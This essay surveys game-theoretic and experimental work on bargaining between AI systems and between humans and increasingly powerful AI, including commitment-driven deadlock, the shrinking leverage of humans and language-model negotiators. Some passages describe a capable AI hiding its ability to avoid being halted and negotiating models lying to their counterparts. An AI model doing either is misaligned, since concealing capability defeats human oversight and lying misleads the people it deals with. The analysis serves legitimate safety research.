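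Overseers who could read an AI's motives that well could probably build one that shared their values, and then they wouldn't need a bargain. A competing company could also release its own AI on worse terms for humanity.

Smaller requests face the same problem. An AI asked to give up only one star system, roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, might still refuse if it thought the chance that its overseers had understood it was even smaller. Reaching that conclusion would take only as much evidence as correctly calling about 80 coin tosses, and the AI could study records of the overseers looking in the wrong places.

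An AI in a successful branch could perhaps read the paperclip AI's code much better than any human overseer. But to help humans in another branch, it would have to spend resources making paperclips in its own, and it might do more good by using those resources to benefit its own branch. Humans therefore get a share in line with their odds only if the AI has the right preferences, the right decision theory and a generous view of those odds, and it would be unwise to count on all three.

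### Would superintelligences skip the fight?

Two superintelligent AIs in the same world might find it easier to trade. Some participants in online debates about AI expect them never to fight, because fighting wastes resources that both want. On this view, the AIs would work out who would probably win and divide everything accordingly. They might even merge into a single AI that pursued a weighted mixture of both sets of goals.

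Supporters of this view have suggested ways for AIs to deal with disagreement about their odds of winning a war. The AIs could simulate the war, or fight a real one in 1% of the universe, and accept the result as binding. If one AI claimed a secret advantage, the other could build a successor AI while the first watched, so that the first could verify that the successor was bound to grant it a larger share if the advantage was real.

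This is close to the proportional rule, and it would reward racing in the same way. If an AI that can destroy half of what its rival values gets better terms in the merger, each AI has a reason to acquire that power before they meet. The AIs might not be able to build trust just by showing each other their code. As DiGiovanni points out, an AI would also have to prove that the code it shows governs what it does.

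Intelligent AI systems may still fail to agree on terms, even if they do what their developers want. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives two reasons. The systems may use different rules to decide which agreements are acceptable. They may also start from different assumptions about each other, so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff. Rationality alone doesn't determine which rule or starting assumptions an agent should adopt.

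The article compares this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it, and the article argues that greater intelligence on both sides would not have guaranteed a peaceful outcome. Two AIs could try to agree on a method for choosing between their rules, but any method will favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the method too.

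Separate development makes such clashes more likely, because a system learns to deal with the partners it meets in training. Something similar may happen with people. The article cites a 2005 study by Henrich and colleagues of the ultimatum game, in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies, a much wider spread than among Western university students.

The article therefore suggests that developers settle the matter early, either by training their systems to be compatible or by building one system together. Developers know less than their future AIs will about which rule would favour them, so they have less to argue over. As with the veil of ignorance described earlier, their ignorance helps less when one side is well ahead.

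### How the power to commit can cause deadlock

Fearon traced wars between rational states to private information and to promises that states can't make credible. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), bargaining can fail even though all commitments are fully credible and neither side has private information in Fearon's sense.

The model has two phases. In the first, each AI can bind itself, for example by ruling out accepting less than half, handing its decisions to a successor, or adopting a particular decision theory. Eventually it settles on a single "program", a complete bargaining procedure that can take the other side's program into account. The second phase begins once each AI knows the other's program. The programs then state their demands and what each side will do if talks fail. The talks end either in agreement or with both sides committed to incompatible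 demands.

In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Her program does well against one that yields and can reach an even split with one that also demands half, but it ends up fighting one that demands 70%.

This can happen even when neither side is greedy and both programs follow respectable principles. In Forethought's model with odds of 80 to 20, the leader's program might demand 80%, following the proportional rule, while the laggard's program might demand 26%, its share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These add up to 106%, so the two race. The laggard loses an offer of 2,000 units and gets a gamble it values at about 6.

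An AI might commit early in the hope that another AI will notice and adapt. The other AI can protect itself by avoiding information about such commitments. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet do so credibly. If Bob knows that she is watching, he has a reason to commit to a high demand before she is ready. She may therefore block news of his commitments until she can make her own. If he does the same, neither will find out that their demands are incompatible until it is too late to change them.

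The AIs could keep their basic demands separate from a clause that lets them renegotiate if those demands conflict. DiGiovanni lists this among the abilities the AIs might develop. It would help most if both sides did it before making any other commitments, though they might still disagree about the terms of the clause.

DiGiovanni doubts that all superintelligences will adopt the same decision theory and therefore recognise the same fair division, as some people hope. The ideal version of the theory requires calculations that no real agent can carry out, and agents that developed separately will probably approximate it differently. If one agent chooses a fair demand, the other may therefore still choose an unfair one. The problem is harder when the parties are unequal, because more than one division can look fair.

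DiGiovanni's model shows that the power to make binding promises is not enough to prevent deadlock. That power would keep the winner from going back on the deal, but it also lets each side commit to a demand the other will never meet. The model doesn't estimate how likely deadlock is, and it leaves out reputation and deals among more than two parties.

### What a weak human side can expect

Humans may also have to bargain with AI systems that are becoming steadily more powerful than they are. Mohseni (2026) asks in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* whether an AI's need for humans is enough to keep them as well off as they were before AI.

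In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive AI has made the resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1. If AI triples their productivity, they need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it can produce towards its own goal with each unit of resources. If humans get too little to maintain the labour and infrastructure the AI relies on, its output falls to a fraction θ of that level, so θ measures the AI's independence from humans.

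Bargaining protects a party only against doing worse than its disagreement point. For humans, that point may be much lower than what they had before AI, because they could lose land, energy or lives in a conflict. They could therefore sensibly accept a deal that leaves them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

Mohseni's main theorem concerns an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Let *x*_h be the share humans need to be as well off as before, and let γ be the fraction of the AI's potential output that humans could destroy if bargaining failed. The AI will prefer a deal that leaves humans better off than before to no deal only if

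*x*_h < 1 − θ + γ

1 − θ is what the AI would lose without human cooperation. Suppose humans need a third of the resources. If the AI is 50% independent and humans can't harm it, a good deal is possible, because the AI would give up as much as half. At 80% independence it would give up at most a fifth, which is too little. If the AI is completely independent, a good deal is possible only if humans can destroy more than a third of its output.

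Greater capability doesn't directly tighten this condition, because it increases what the AI can produce with and without humans in the same proportion. But it makes any fixed amount of damage matter less. Destroying 400 units can reduce the potential output of an AI with a capability of 1,000 by as much as 40%, but that of an AI with a capability of 10,000 by only 4%.

Even if the condition holds, humans may not get a good deal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives them only enough to keep them working, or what they would have after a conflict, whichever is more. Mohseni follows one illustrative path on which the AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Humans fall below their old level 27% of the way along this path, before the AI's independence rules out a good deal at 63%.

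Once humans have no leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. Let α be the weight the AI gives to the human payoff, with the rest going to its own goal. If the AI is fully independent, humans can be better off than before only if α is at least

κ*x*_h/(κ*x*_h + 0.63)

where 0.63 is the human payoff before AI. If humans need a third of the resources, the minimum weight is about 84% when capability is 10, 98% when it is 100 and 99.8% when it is 1,000. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal with every unit it leaves to humans, so it has to care about them more to do so.

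This last result depends on more resources always helping the AI achieve its goals. If AI raised human productivity as fast as its own capability grew, humans would need an ever smaller share and the minimum weight would stay at about 61%. Humans would also keep their old standard of living if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything they have. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that the AI's independence and bargaining power will grow with its capability.

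On these assumptions, humans resemble a laggard whose odds of winning keep falling. Mohseni adds a second period in which humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI. They do so if they expect worse terms later, much like Fearon's declining state. Halting may leave both sides worse off. The AI could avoid this by committing to give humans a share later, but the commitment device would have to bind an AI that may eventually be able to get around it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while humans still have leverage.

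An AI that cares somewhat about humans can make this problem worse. In one worked example where the AI doesn't care about humans, they halt the transition at a loss to both sides in 65% of the later situations Mohseni considers. The figure rises to 86% if the AI gives humans' payoff a weight of 0.8, because they already have a good deal that they don't want to risk. Such halts disappear once the weight reaches 0.998.

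Humans may also be unable to tell how capable the AI has become. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, an AI that wants to continue has a reason to hide its ability, whatever its values. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable AI hides its ability if doing so lowers its payoff by a small enough amount and such AIs are not too common. A deal that tied shares to capability would need some other way to measure it.

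Humans are not a single party either. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the AI's essential inputs, such as computing power. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is about 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. At 50% independence, everyone else already needs the AI to give human payoffs a weight of 0.81 to be better off.

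### How language models bargain from unequal positions

People already use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to negotiate for them. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models take account of who is in the stronger position. Two copies of a model negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were.

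In a house-sale experiment, the four small OpenAI models tested mostly ignored differences in bargaining strength. GPT-4.1-nano typically sold the house for $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. Human pairs usually agreed on $230,000, but they negotiated only from equal positions, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have adapted better.

Later work with more capable models found a different result. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between buyers and sellers using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Both sides' instructions stated how much each would lose from delay. In bargaining theory, the side that loses less from delay is stronger. The difference in these losses accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares, so the models clearly responded to at least one kind of strength.

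The split of the gains also varied with the company that made the model. When the same model played both sides, buyers received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. There is no theoretical reason for this variation. It fits the Center on Long-Term Risk's concern that separately developed systems will have different habits, though here the models still reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations.

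However, they took about three rounds on average, while theory predicts 1.25. Under the assumed penalty for delay, this destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. In a race where each month changes the odds, delay could do even more damage.

A party with a weaker model may do worse without realising it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The stronger model, Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the weaker Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying, where the median price was $12. Haiku sold one broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that buyers with weaker models paid roughly 2% more.

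A party that is behind in AI could be at a double disadvantage, since it will probably also have worse AI to negotiate for it. But the more capable model doesn't always win. Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller when it faced other companies' models. The least capable models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, while the most capable models never did. A government could guard against such deals by having a separate program check each offer.

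In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some AI models what the other side in a negotiation valued. The models described these preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. If this holds for negotiations over an AI race, whoever proposes the first division could have a large advantage.

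In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models with private information systematically lied to the other side but gained nothing from it. Training both sides to bargain better made them more aggressive, and their combined gains fell below those of untrained models. Developers who train negotiators to win could therefore produce systems that waste part of the surplus.

A veto can protect a weak party, but it doesn't ensure a deal. In Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, a language model played three representatives, each told to do its best for its own group. In an earlier study that Ali describes, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. When all three had to agree, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone.

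Ali then used a different model to run 60 games in which any representative could block the offer. Two of the four plans would have helped everyone, yet the proposer chose one of them in only 6 games. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. The voters approved every offer that helped everyone and blocked every offer that didn't, so nearly all the missed agreements came from the choice of proposal. A neutral mediator who identified the plans that benefit both sides might therefore help AI negotiators more than better instructions on how to vote.

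The commitment problem also appears in a recent experiment. Economists call it "hold-up" when one party invests in a deal and the other then demands better terms. One possible protection is an option contract, which gives a party the right to trade later at a set price. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested such contracts in 1,440 games, using models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The options didn't prevent hold-up when the models could renegotiate them. Two companies that sent AI agents to negotiate a division of the prize would still need a way to stop the winner from reopening the terms.
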